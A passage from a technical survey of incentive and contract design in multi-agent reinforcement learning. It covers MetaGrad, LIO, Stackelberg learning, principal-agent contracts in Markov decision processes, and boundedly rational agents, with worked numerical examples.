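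With the curriculum, MetaGrad again beat the AI Economist's method. It also beat the federal rates in three of the four runs. In the fourth, its welfare dropped suddenly after about 150,000 episodes. The AI Economist's method never ended with higher welfare than the federal rates, although Zheng and colleagues had reported that it did.

That discrepancy makes the baseline less convincing. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the method from published information and used a smaller map. They chose its settings by starting with 128 combinations and dropping the worse half after every 500 episodes, which leaves one after 3,500. The cap on taxes takes 8,000 episodes to disappear, so this search could not have tested the method under its full tax range. The experiment shows that MetaGrad can do well without a curriculum, but it is weaker evidence that the AI Economist's method does badly when well tuned.

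One MetaGrad run shows that the designer can still favor a policy whose gains are temporary. After 1,300 episodes, it had found very high taxes on skilled agents, which made incomes almost equal. Welfare rose sharply because the agents had not yet reduced their work. They soon did, and productivity reached its lowest point at around episode 8,900. The designer then changed its taxes, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 while equality stayed roughly constant. In all its experiments, MetaGrad accounted for only one agent update ahead. Over such a short horizon, a tax that gradually discourages work can seem beneficial, and a useful payment can seem too expensive if the agent learns slowly.

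### What the principal has to know about its agents

One objection to LIO and MetaGrad is that a real principal seldom has access to an agent's policy or learning algorithm. MetaGrad's designer, for example, uses the agents' parameters and gradients directly. Incentives also have to affect rewards smoothly. Tolls and tax rates do, even when the environment's other rules are abrupt, but an incentive that an agent either receives or doesn't, such as a permit, has no gradient.

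Yang and colleagues partly answer the objection with a decentralised version of LIO. After each episode, a player estimates another player's policy by finding the parameters that make the other player's observed actions most likely. It then simulates that player's next update and differentiates through the simulation. This version solved Escape Room with two and three players but learned more slowly.

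With this opponent modelling, the principal uses an estimate of the agent's parameters instead of the true ones. It still has to observe or estimate the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and it has to know that the agent learns by reinforcement learning. If it assumes too high a learning rate, it will overestimate the effect of each incentive. LIO also assumes that no agent can refuse an incentive.

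*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) requires less knowledge of the agents. The leader needs to know only the followers' policies, not their reward functions or update rules. The followers first learn a response to the leader's current policy. The leader then improves its policy against the response it observes, and the process repeats.

In exchange, they assume that each side has a single best response, which changes smoothly with the other side's policy. Suppose a change of size x in the leader's policy changes the follower's response by at most $d_F x$, and a change of size y in the follower's policy changes the leader's response by at most $d_L y$. If $d_L d_F$ is below 1, every round brings the policies closer to a unique stable pair. If the product is 0.4, for example, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.04 after one round and 0.016 after two.

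A perfectly rational lever-puller breaks this assumption, because its response jumps from never pulling to always pulling as the payment passes 1. He and colleagues therefore make the choices gradual. In their approach, a lever-puller would pull with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(u-1)}},$$

where e is now the mathematical constant and α controls how sharply the agent responds. With α = 5, raising the payment from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the probability from about 0.38 to 0.62. This makes learning more stable, at the price of some distance from the true best response.

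The leader holds the follower's policy fixed when it improves its own. This can work if the follower's policy takes the current incentive as an input, since the leader can then predict the response to a different offer. But if the follower's policy is to pull a lever with probability 0.6 whatever the payment, the leader's best move is to pay nothing, and the follower will then learn to stop pulling. They settle at no payment and hardly any pulling, an outcome the leader would not choose if it took the follower's learning into account.

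He and colleagues tested their approach on electricity prices in a simulated three-part grid. A utility sets charges to even out the share of income that households spend on electricity. Three followers manage solar panels and batteries for groups of households with different incomes, and they respond to the utility's charges and to market prices. Over five runs of 100 simulated days, the utility learned to set higher fixed charges for richer households, and wholesale prices became less volatile. The followers updated their policies every three hours and the utility every three days, so the followers had only 24 updates to respond to each new tariff. He and colleagues compared the market prices with those in a simulation without learning, so the experiment does not show whether their method finds better tariffs than MetaGrad or a response phase.

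Methods from 2026 use data about how agents respond instead of requiring knowledge of their update rule. The framework for language-model agents described earlier learns a model of the follower from examples. Agarwal and colleagues' black-box method needs no model or gradient from the agents, only measurements of how they respond, and the same can be true when a language model acts as the policymaker. But the agents must adapt again for each measurement, a burden that LIO and MetaGrad were designed to avoid.

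## Contracts that pay for outcomes

M3RL's manager could see everything its workers did, and the designers in Escape Room and Cleanup could reward individual actions. Many principals, however, see only results, which depend partly on luck. Ivanov and colleagues study this situation over many steps by putting economists' hidden-effort problem in a Markov decision process.

At each step, the principal sees the state s and offers a contract b, which promises a non-negative payment b(o) for each possible outcome o. The agent sees the state and the contract and chooses an action a. The action leads to an outcome, partly by chance, and the outcome determines the probabilities of the next state. The rewards for the step are

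$$\text{agent: } r(s,a) + b(o), \qquad \text{principal: } r^p(s,o) - b(o).$$

Here r(s, a) is usually negative because it represents a cost. Both parties maximise their total payoff over the whole task, so an agent may accept a worse contract now to reach a state where it will earn more later.

The agent's policy takes the contract as an input. It therefore covers every offer the principal could make, including offers it never does make.

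### Solving the two problems in turn

When the principal's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards include the payments. When the agent's policy is fixed, the principal also faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions are the contracts it offers, and the agent's reactions are part of the environment.

Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm alternates between these two problems. It starts with any payment policy, such as paying nothing, and finds the agent's best response to every possible contract in every state. It then finds the principal's best policy given those responses. It repeats these two steps until the principal's policy stops changing.

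The proof that this works starts at the last step of the task. Nothing follows that step, so the agent's response there depends only on the contract. The agent's response and the principal's contract at that step are therefore both correct in the first round. In the second round, the agent uses the correct last-step contracts to value the states it might reach. It can then respond correctly one step earlier, which lets the principal find the right contract there too. Each round corrects at least one more step, working backwards. If the steps run from 0 to T, every contract is correct after at most T + 1 rounds.

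The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's contract is its best choice in every possible state. Game theorists usually find such equilibria by backward induction, solving the last decisions first. That method needs a full description of the task, whereas the alternating algorithm updates whole policies and can learn them from experience with Q-learning.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes had shown that a leader trained against a follower that immediately best-responds can fail to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. The two results are compatible because the same procedure converges to a different equilibrium.

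The guarantee holds only for tasks that have a last step. Ivanov and colleagues give an example of an endless task with two states in which the algorithm never settles. The principal earns 1.5 whenever the state changes. The agent can make a change likely through effort, which costs it 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. In the first round, the principal calculates that a payment of 1.25 is enough to get the agent to leave the first state. But if the principal offers this on every visit, the agent has a reason to stay where the offer is available, since it can still occasionally collect the payment by luck without the effort. The payment needed to get the agent to leave then rises to about 1.65, which is more than the change is worth to the principal. The principal goes back to paying nothing, and the cycle repeats.

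### Finding the cheapest contract

The agent's Q-function depends on the contract, and there are infinitely many contracts. Ivanov and colleagues avoid having to learn a value for each one by splitting the function into two parts:

$$Q\big((s,b),a\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[b(o) \mid s,a\big] + \overline{Q}(s,a).$$

The expectation is the average payment the agent would receive at this step. The truncated Q-function, $\overline{Q}$, accounts for the cost of the action and the best return the agent can expect afterwards. $\overline{Q}$ does not depend on the current contract, so the agent learns one number for each state and action and adds the expected payment from whatever contract the principal offers.

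This split also gives the principal a linear program. The cheapest contract that makes the agent choose action a* in state s solves

$$\min_{b \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[b(o) \mid s,a^*\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[b(o) \mid s,a^*\big] + \overline{Q}(s,a^*) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[b(o) \mid s,a\big] + \overline{Q}(s,a) \ \text{ for every action } a.$$

The principal then picks the most profitable action to induce, as in the one-decision problem. The only change is that $\overline{Q}$ replaces the cost of effort, so the program also accounts for what the agent expects to earn later. The principal must know the agent's truncated Q-values, at least during training.

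### A project with two stages

Suppose the agent in the earlier effort example does its job twice, with no discounting. As before, working costs it 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and each success is worth 14/9 to the principal. The first outcome determines the state for the second stage, but the job is the same in either state.

The second stage is identical to the single job. The principal pays 1 for a success, expects a profit of 0.5 and leaves the agent with 0.1. In the first stage, the agent therefore expects 0.1 later whatever happens, which makes its truncated values −0.7 for working and 0.1 for shirking. A payment of x for a first success induces work if

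$$0.9x - 0.7 \ \ge\ 0.1x + 0.1,$$

so x must again be at least 1. The principal pays 1 per success throughout and earns 1.0.

Now suppose the principal can commit in advance to paying nothing in the second stage if the first one fails. The agent would then shirk and earn nothing after a failure. Since it would lose its later gain of 0.1, its truncated values become −0.71 for working and 0.01 for shirking, and a first payment of 0.9 is enough. The principal earns

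$$0.9\left(\tfrac{14}{9} - 0.9 + 0.5\right) + 0.1\left(0.1 \times \tfrac{14}{9}\right) \approx 1.056.$$

Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 in their appendix because they set the principal's value after a failure to zero. But an unpaid agent still succeeds one time in ten, which adds the remaining 0.016. Their figure would be exact if the project ended at the first failure.

| | Paying 1 throughout | Threatening to pay nothing after a failure |
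|---|---|---|
| First payment | 1 | 0.9 |
| Principal's expected profit | 1.0 | 1.056 |
| Agent's expected gain | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Combined gain | 1.2 | 1.156 |

The principal pays 1 throughout in the subgame-perfect equilibrium and makes the threat in the Stackelberg equilibrium. After a failure, it would earn 0.5 by offering the usual contract but only 0.156 by carrying out the threat, so it would offer the contract if it could change its mind. An agent that expected this would not work for a first payment of 0.9.

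The threat also wastes some of the project's value, because an agent that works still fails one time in ten, and the principal then has to give up a profitable second stage. Ivanov and colleagues prefer subgame-perfect contracts partly for this reason. An agent that is exploring, or that misjudges its options, will trigger the punishment more often.

Threats are useful here because the principal can't see the agent's effort, which leaves the agent with a gain it could lose. If the principal could see actions, it would pay exactly 0.8 for work, and the agent would gain nothing in any later state. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the two equilibria coincide in that case, and that the alternating algorithm finds them in one round if it starts with no payments.

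### Commitment and memory

Some principals can commit to a policy, for example by publishing a payment rule that they cannot change. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, look for the best policy for such a principal.

In the two-stage project, the second state reveals whether the first stage succeeded. If both outcomes led to the same state, a principal that looked only at the current state would have to offer the same contract after a success and after a failure. It would need to remember the first outcome to make the threat. Bollini and colleagues prove that policies without memory can earn less than policies with it, and that even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case.

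Memory makes the calculation easier, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Bollini and colleagues show that the principal can compress a history into one number, the return it has promised the agent for the rest of the task. In the two-stage project, this promise is 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. It first computes a policy under which the agent could gain slightly by deviating, then changes the payments to remove that gain with little loss to the principal.

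*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result when each party can see things the other cannot. The principal can also ask the agent for information and send signals of its own.

The two equilibria are easy to confuse. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same model as Ivanov and colleagues and states the principal's problem as finding the best policy to commit to. But it then calculates the contracts backwards, choosing the most profitable one in each later state. On the two-stage project, this method gives 1.0 instead of 1.056. Bollini and colleagues accordingly describe this method as a search for a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

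### Errors in learned contracts

Ivanov and colleagues first tested learned contracts on random projects with ten levels and 1,023 states. In each state, the agent chose high or low effort, which led to the matching outcome with probability 0.9. Under the optimal policy, the principal paid for high effort in about 60% of states. To save time, the researchers updated the principal and the agent together instead of fully solving each one's problem in turn.

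They then tested the principal's contracts against an agent that calculated its best response exactly. Over five runs on each of three projects, the principal's profit was about 2% below the optimum, although it chose the right action to induce in only about 90% of states. Most of its errors were probably in states that the project rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

These good results are not certain, because a contract that pays slightly too little can lose the agent's effort altogether. Ivanov and colleagues address this by paying slightly more than the estimated minimum, which they call nudging. If the principal's estimates of the agent's values may be wrong by up to E, it could overestimate the intended action by E and underestimate an alternative by E. The principal therefore sets payments so that the intended action's estimated value to the agent is at least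 2E higher than that of any alternative.

In the single-stage effort example, suppose E is 0.01. The agent must then prefer working by 0.02. Working raises the probability of success by 0.8, so the payment rises by 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, to 1.025. The principal's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.4775, a much smaller loss than underpaying would cause.

Over a whole task, nudging guarantees the principal a profit of at least

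$$\text{optimum} \;-\; 2D_0 \;-\; \frac{2}{d_{\min}}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t E_t .$$

D₀ is the maximum total error in the principal's estimates of its own values, and $E_t$ is the maximum error in its estimates of the agent's values at step t, including errors carried back from later steps. $d_{\min}$ measures how clearly outcomes reveal actions. For the outcome that best identifies the intended action, it is the smallest gap between that outcome's probability under the intended action and its probability under any other action. In the effort example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If two actions produce almost the same outcomes, $d_{\min}$ is close to zero and the guarantee is almost useless.

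The guarantee also requires each action to have an identifying outcome, one that it makes more likely than every other action does. Having at least as many outcomes as actions does not ensure this, although Ivanov and colleagues say it does. For example, the probabilities of a poor, fair and good result might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with low effort, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 with medium effort, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with high effort. Medium effort does not make any result more likely than both of the other levels do, so a payment for one result cannot single it out.

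### Making cooperation safe for each agent

With several agents, a contract can create a good equilibrium without removing a bad one. This happened in Ahilan and Dayan's coordination game when the added reward was too small. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
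| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the principal pays each player 1 if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation then gives 4 each, and neither player can gain by defecting alone. But mutual defection is still stable, because a player that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 2. Learning agents could settle on either outcome.

The principal can prevent this by also promising 2 to a player that cooperates alone. Cooperating then pays as much as defecting whatever the other player does, so under the usual tie-breaking assumption each player cooperates. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. If both players cooperate, the principal never has to make the extra payment.

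In a longer task, an agent's best choice can depend on what the others would do in every future state, and a network cannot practically account for all of this. As an approximation, Ivanov and colleagues assume that each of the other agents either always follows the principal's advice or always ignores the principal.

### The Coin Game

They applied this method to the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The group does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone, but agents that learn selfishly take them. The main experiments used a 7×7 grid and episodes of 50 steps.

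The principal's objective was ten times the agents' total reward, minus its payments, so saving money was a secondary aim. At each step, it recommended an action to each agent and paid the agent for following it. The principal could see both agents' actions, so this experiment did not test hidden effort.

After training the principal, Ivanov and colleagues kept it fixed and trained two new agents from scratch. The agents learned independently, and the principal had no access to their networks. Their total reward closely matched that of fully cooperative agents, and payments were just above 30% of that reward. The agents followed the principal's advice in about 80% to 90% of the states in an average episode. On average, an agent could gain almost nothing by switching from the recommended policy to its own.

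For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues gave the agents a constant share of the group's reward, distributing the same proportion as the learned contracts. Welfare was much lower under this scheme. A constant share gives an agent too much in states where it would have cooperated anyway and too little in states where it is strongly tempted to take the other agent's coin.

An easier version, with a 3×3 grid and 20 steps, produced worse results. During training, the principal again estimated that about 30% would be enough. But the new agents did not cooperate fully and did no better than with a constant share. Each agent could gain 5% to 10% by abandoning the recommended policy, given the other's actual behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the cause is their approximation of the other agents' behaviour.

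They then increased the payments by an amount equal to 10% of the group's reward. With this increase, welfare reached the cooperative level, and the agents followed the advice about 90% of the time instead of 80%. The constant-share scheme still fell short after an equal increase. Without the new agents, the failure would have gone unnoticed, because the principal's training results looked good on both grids.

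### Contracts that agents propose to each other

An outside principal needs money to pay agents. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) removes the need for a principal by letting agents offer contracts to each other. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between the players. If everyone accepts, the rule applies for the whole game. If anyone refuses, they play without it. The transfers always add up to zero, so any reward one agent receives comes from other agents. After accepting a contract, agents can still choose any action.

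In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under a contract in which a defector pays the other player 1.5, both get −1.5 if only one defects. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does, and both sign because they expect −1 instead of −2. Ivanov and colleagues' limited liability condition would rule out this contract because it fines an agent.

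Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. One agent proposes a contract, and the others will accept it if it leaves them as well off as they would be without one. The proposer keeps everything above that level, so it earns the most when the total is as large as possible.

By the same argument, the outcome can be very unfair, because only the proposer benefits. Letting agents take turns proposing contracts would not be a simple remedy. Christoffersen and colleagues show that when two or more agents can propose them, an equilibrium may no longer maximise total reward, because an agent can steer the game towards states that improve its position before the next offer.

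Ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in simple games but had difficulty in larger ones. An agent cannot judge what a contract is worth until it has learned to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA, therefore trains agents under randomly chosen contracts for 90% of its episodes. It then freezes how the agents play under each contract and trains them only to propose, accept and refuse contracts.

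MOCA was tested with two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs of each experiment. In one game, an ambulance is stuck behind other cars at a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and an ordinary car's by only 1, so the ambulance can give the cars some of its reward to let it through and still benefit. In this game and in larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest, a game about overconsumption, MOCA performed as well as or better than a single program trained to control everyone. The number of action combinations to explore probably hurt the single program's performance. With only two agents, Cleanup and Harvest had little conflict to resolve, and MOCA had no clear advantage over the single program.

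These agents chose only one number in a contract that the designers had already written. In Cleanup, for example, they chose a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. Ivanov and colleagues' principal learns both when to pay and how much. Ivanov and colleagues also compared it with a constant-share contract inspired by the earlier work, but that contract used outside money and had no proposals or votes, so its poor result is not evidence against contracts between agents.

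### Why a fixed budget makes the problem hard

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal with a fixed budget for bonuses. The principal can attach a bonus to any action in any state and, unlike Ivanov and colleagues' principal, loses no reward by paying it. But all the bonuses it offers, including those the agent never collects, cannot total more than the budget.

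This limit makes the problem NP-hard even when each decision is simple. Suppose a task starts in one of three states with equal probability. In each state, the agent can take an action that benefits the principal but lowers its own reward.

| State | Cost to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

A bonus equal to the cost is enough, and the budget is 4. The principal does better with bonuses in states B and C, which have a combined value of 6, than with a bonus in A. State A offers the best value per unit spent, but a bonus there leaves only 1, too little for B or C. With many states, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Without the budget, the principal could use backward induction to decide about each state separately.

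Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two types of task. For tasks shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way, their algorithm does at least as well as the best policy for the original budget if it can exceed that budget by a small percentage. The algorithm can work upwards from the ends of the branches because a bonus that exactly compensates the agent does not change the agent's total return. For tasks without randomness, a second algorithm comes close to the best result but needs a slightly larger budget.

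### Learning what to pay

A principal that does not know the agent's costs or the environment has to experiment, and it loses money whenever it offers a bad contract. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with using the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that regret, the total loss over K episodes, can grow roughly as √K in tasks with several steps if the principal knows the agent's costs. Running 100 times as many episodes then cuts the average loss per episode by about a factor of ten. When the principal doesn't know the costs, they prove a bound of roughly K^(2/3) for tasks with a single decision. In their model, the principal sees each action after the outcome but cannot base payments on the action. Gan and colleagues prove a K^(2/3) bound on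 both parties' regret in their model with private information.

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent already understands the environment and best-responds in every episode. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) allows the agent to misunderstand the environment, so the principal has to work out what the agent believes about it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* lets the agent learn instead of best-responding in every episode, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

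In that paper, the principal first searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each state. It keeps an offer in place for a batch of episodes, then halves the range of possible payments based on how often the agent accepted. If a payment must lie between 0 and 1, ten batches narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. The principal then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to decide which actions to pay for. Average welfare approaches the optimum if the batches are long enough for the agent to adapt and the agent keeps visiting every state.

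In the paper's simulation, a Q-learning agent crosses a line of cells by either a fast, polluting route or a cleaner, more costly one, and a fixed subsidy pays it to choose the cleaner route. The subsidy raised welfare and reduced pollution, which shows that a well-chosen payment can help. Because the subsidy was fixed, the simulation does not test whether the method's search would find such a payment.

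Other recent methods look for contracts of a particular form. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal and several agents together by policy gradient, with linear contracts that pay agents in proportion to the rewards they collect. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains a network to produce payments for games in which several agents each act once and the principal sees only the outcome.

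Scoring a contract can require training a whole group of agents, so *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents cPMES, a method that uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the contracts tested so far and uses it to choose the next one. The model predicts both how well a contract will perform and whether the agents will be willing to take part.

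The experiment used a version of Cleanup with five agents that harvest apples. The principal could recruit up to five cleaners and tax the harvesters to pay them. In each of five runs, the method evaluated only 20 contracts, including ten initial designs. The best contract recruited all five cleaners with a tax of 4%. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 without cleaners to 49.96, while each cleaner earned 0.28, barely above the required minimum of 0. The harvesters were better off even after tax, but much of the gain may have come from having five more workers. Measuring the effect of the contract itself would require a comparison with ten agents and no tax.

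## The assumption that agents are fully rational

The best contract in the effort example pays exactly 1 for a success and depends on the agent working for 1 but shirking for 0.99. Real agents are unlikely to be this exact. But full rationality combines several assumptions, and a system may need only some of them.

| Premise | Systems that rely on it | Systems that do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent best-responds to its incentives | The static contract; Ivanov and colleagues; *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* | M3RL; LIO and MetaGrad; feudal workers still in training |
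| The agent breaks ties in the principal's favour | The static contract; Ivanov and colleagues' theory | MetaGrad, which pays slightly more than the agent's cost |
| The agent understands the environment | The static contract; Ivanov and colleagues' exact algorithm | M3RL, whose workers ignore what they cannot do |
| The principal can predict the agent's response | Ivanov and colleagues, during training; LIO and MetaGrad | M3RL and Agarwal and colleagues' black-box method, which learn the response from behaviour |
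| Information costs the principal nothing | All of the above | None |

Some systems need to assume that agents are fully rational at only one stage. Gerstgrasser and Parkes let followers learn slowly, but their theorem requires scoring the leader only against followers that have reached a best response. When Brero and colleagues broke this condition in a version of the restaurant game that penalised mismatches, the leader settled on the wrong restaurant in all 25 runs.

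When there is one agent, the easiest assumption to drop is that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, because a tiny extra payment removes the tie. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) still describes this as the common assumption. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) compares agents that break ties for the principal with agents that break them against it, in a setting where the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Its result suggests that the tie-breaking rule generally makes no difference in that setting.

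The assumption is much stronger when there are several agents. Ivanov and colleagues assume in their theory that if there are several equilibria, the agents coordinate on the one the principal prefers. They acknowledge that independent learners have no reason to do this and usually fail to reach tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. For this reason, they aim for dominant strategies in their Coin Game contracts.

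### Noisy workers and learning workers

Mu and colleagues write that M3RL, Shi and colleagues' expensive-coordination method and Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies "do not consider bounded rationality", which is decision-making that falls short of a best response because of noise, limited information or the effort of thinking. This criticism is fair for the principals but too strong for the agents. None of the three systems penalizes its principal for using information, which is the limit that interests Mu and colleagues most.

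Shu and Tian say that M3RL makes no assumption about how workers decide. Their workers are not best responders, since they ignore their own chances of success, and one experiment replaced some of their actions with random ones. But the random actions disturbed only a worker's route. Its choice of goal remained exact, so a larger bonus could not make it more reliable. A larger bonus would help an agent that chooses noisily between goals, because it would make the right choice clearer.

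The agents in the other two systems are reinforcement learners, which do not best-respond until they have finished training. Ahilan and Dayan trained their workers before the manager for this reason. This problem is temporary, because a manager can wait for a learner to improve. If a worker's errors are permanent, the manager has to account for them when it chooses incentives.

Mu and colleagues also assume that agents best-respond in their own formal problem. They relax this assumption in their one-step experiments. In their longer experiments, the agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, much like the agents in the systems Mu and colleagues criticise.

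### Quantal response

In the one-step experiments, Mu and colleagues' agent follows a quantal response, a rule under which better actions are likelier but never certain. If u(a) is the agent's expected utility from action a, it chooses a with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(a')}}.$$

Here β is the agent's precision. It is the same quantity as α in He and colleagues' formula for a lever-puller, which covers the two-action case. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. Mistakes that reduce the agent's reward slightly are common, and those that reduce it a lot are rare.

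In the effort example, a payment of x per success makes working worth 0.8(x − 1) more to the agent than shirking. A quantal agent therefore works with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8\beta(x-1)}}.$$

The chance of success is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the principal's expected profit is

$$\left(\tfrac{14}{9} - x\right)(0.1 + 0.8p).$$

At a payment of 1 the agent is indifferent, so it works half the time, and the profit is 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.28, instead of 0.5. This holds for every finite precision, even if the agent almost never chooses a much worse option, because working and not working are equally good for it under this contract.

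The principal can do better by adjusting the payment to the agent's precision.

| Precision β | Best payment | Probability of working | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Best response | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The principal should pay a fairly precise agent more than 1. The extra payment is largest at moderate precision, when it produces the most additional work, and shrinks as the agent's errors disappear.

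At the top of the table, an agent that chooses at random works half the time without pay, so the principal earns more from it than from a perfectly rational agent. The agent loses 0.4 on average and would do better to shirk every time. The principal's profits come from the agent's mistakes and would end if the agent's owner noticed and withdrew it. A more precise agent works less when the payment is below 1 and more when it is above 1. The best attainable profit is therefore lowest at the precision where the best payment is exactly 1.

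Noise smooths the sudden drop in profit just below a payment of 1, but it does not always make the right payment easy to find. At a precision of 10, the principal earns about 0.16 by paying nothing and only 0.12 by paying 0.5, because the agent still hardly ever works. If the principal started at zero and raised the payment in small steps, its profit would fall and it would return to paying nothing, even though the best payment is 1.09.

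Mu and colleagues found a much weaker effect. When information was free, their learned payment schedules depended only slightly on the agent's precision. At every precision tested, the schedules closely fitted a formula that the economist James Mirrlees derived in 1976 (r² of at least 0.98). Their agent was risk-averse and could choose between several levels of effort, so a small error might mean slightly less effort instead of none. The effect in the example is probably large partly because the agent there has only two actions.

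### Planning for the worst mistake

To use quantal response, a principal has to know how noisy the agent's choices are. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) requires only a limit on the size of the agent's mistakes. The agent may take any action whose expected utility is less than δ below the best, and the principal assumes it will take the one that is worst for the principal.

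In the effort example, the remedy works like Ivanov and colleagues' nudging. With δ = 0.01, a payment of 1.0125 rules out shirking and leaves a profit of about 0.489. The extra payment guarantees effort because this agent never makes a mistake of δ or more, whereas a quantal agent sometimes would.

Contracts with many actions can be far more sensitive. When all the costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the best robust contract earns at least

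$$\text{OPT} - 2\sqrt{\delta} + \delta,$$

where OPT is the best profit from an exact agent that breaks ties in the principal's favour. With δ = 0.01, the loss could be as much as 0.19, nineteen times the size of the agent's largest mistake. They also construct examples that come arbitrarily close to this limit as the number of actions grows. An agent can therefore be almost perfectly rational and still cost the principal a large part of its profit.

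### Agents with the wrong model of the environment

An agent that chooses perfectly can also make mistakes if it misjudges what its actions will do. In the effort example, suppose the agent believes that work always succeeds, when the true probability is 0.9. It expects work to raise its chance of payment by 0.9 instead of 0.8, so it will work for a payment of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The principal's profit rises to 0.6. The agent expects to gain about 0.09 but gains nothing on average.

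If the agent instead believes that work succeeds with probability 0.7, it needs a payment of 1.33, and the profit falls to 0.2. A principal unaware of this pessimism would offer 1, and the agent would shirk, leaving a profit of about 0.06.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* extends this to tasks with several steps. The principal knows the true probabilities and the agent's costs. For each action it might want the agent to take, it looks for the contract with the lowest expected payment under the true probabilities, among those that make the agent prefer that action under the probabilities the agent believes. Payments depend on the next state, so the principal can promise large payments in states whose probability the agent overestimates.

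The researchers used 20 small random tasks to compare cases where the principal and agent held the same beliefs with cases where their beliefs differed. The principal always had full knowledge of the agent's model. When beliefs differed, the principal promised more but paid out less and made a higher profit, while the agent overestimated what it would earn. So an agent's misunderstanding doesn't necessarily hurt the principal, if the principal knows exactly what the agent has misunderstood.

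When the principal does not know the agent's beliefs, it starts with about 300 candidate models of them and gives each the same probability. In every episode it draws one candidate according to these probabilities, offers the contract that would be best if that candidate were right, and observes what the agent does. It then raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the agent's actions. The principal learns nothing about the agent's beliefs from the state changes themselves, because they follow the true transition probabilities.

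The principal's beliefs converged on the agent's model within the experiment's 200 episodes when each episode had three decisions. When each had only one, the beliefs sometimes converged on a wrong model, because the agent rarely visited some states and several candidate models fitted its behaviour equally well.

The researchers then removed the agent's true model from the list, which is more realistic because a real principal is unlikely to have the exact model. If the principal assumed exact best responses, a single unexpected action would rule out a candidate, even one that was almost right, so they updated the probabilities as if the agent followed a quantal response. The principal still lost less when the list contained models close to the agent's, but its estimate no longer converged. The experiments let the principal see every action, and the method has no theoretical guarantee yet.

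### Learning preferences from responses

A principal may understand the environment but not what the agents want. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that each choose a number, such as how much electricity to use, and pay a charge per unit. Suppose a household uses 1.5 units when there is no charge and 1 unit when the charge is 1. It uses electricity until the benefit of a little more equals the charge, so this marginal benefit is 0 at 1.5 units and 1 at 1 unit. If the marginal benefit falls linearly, a charge of 0.6 will bring the household to 1.2 units.

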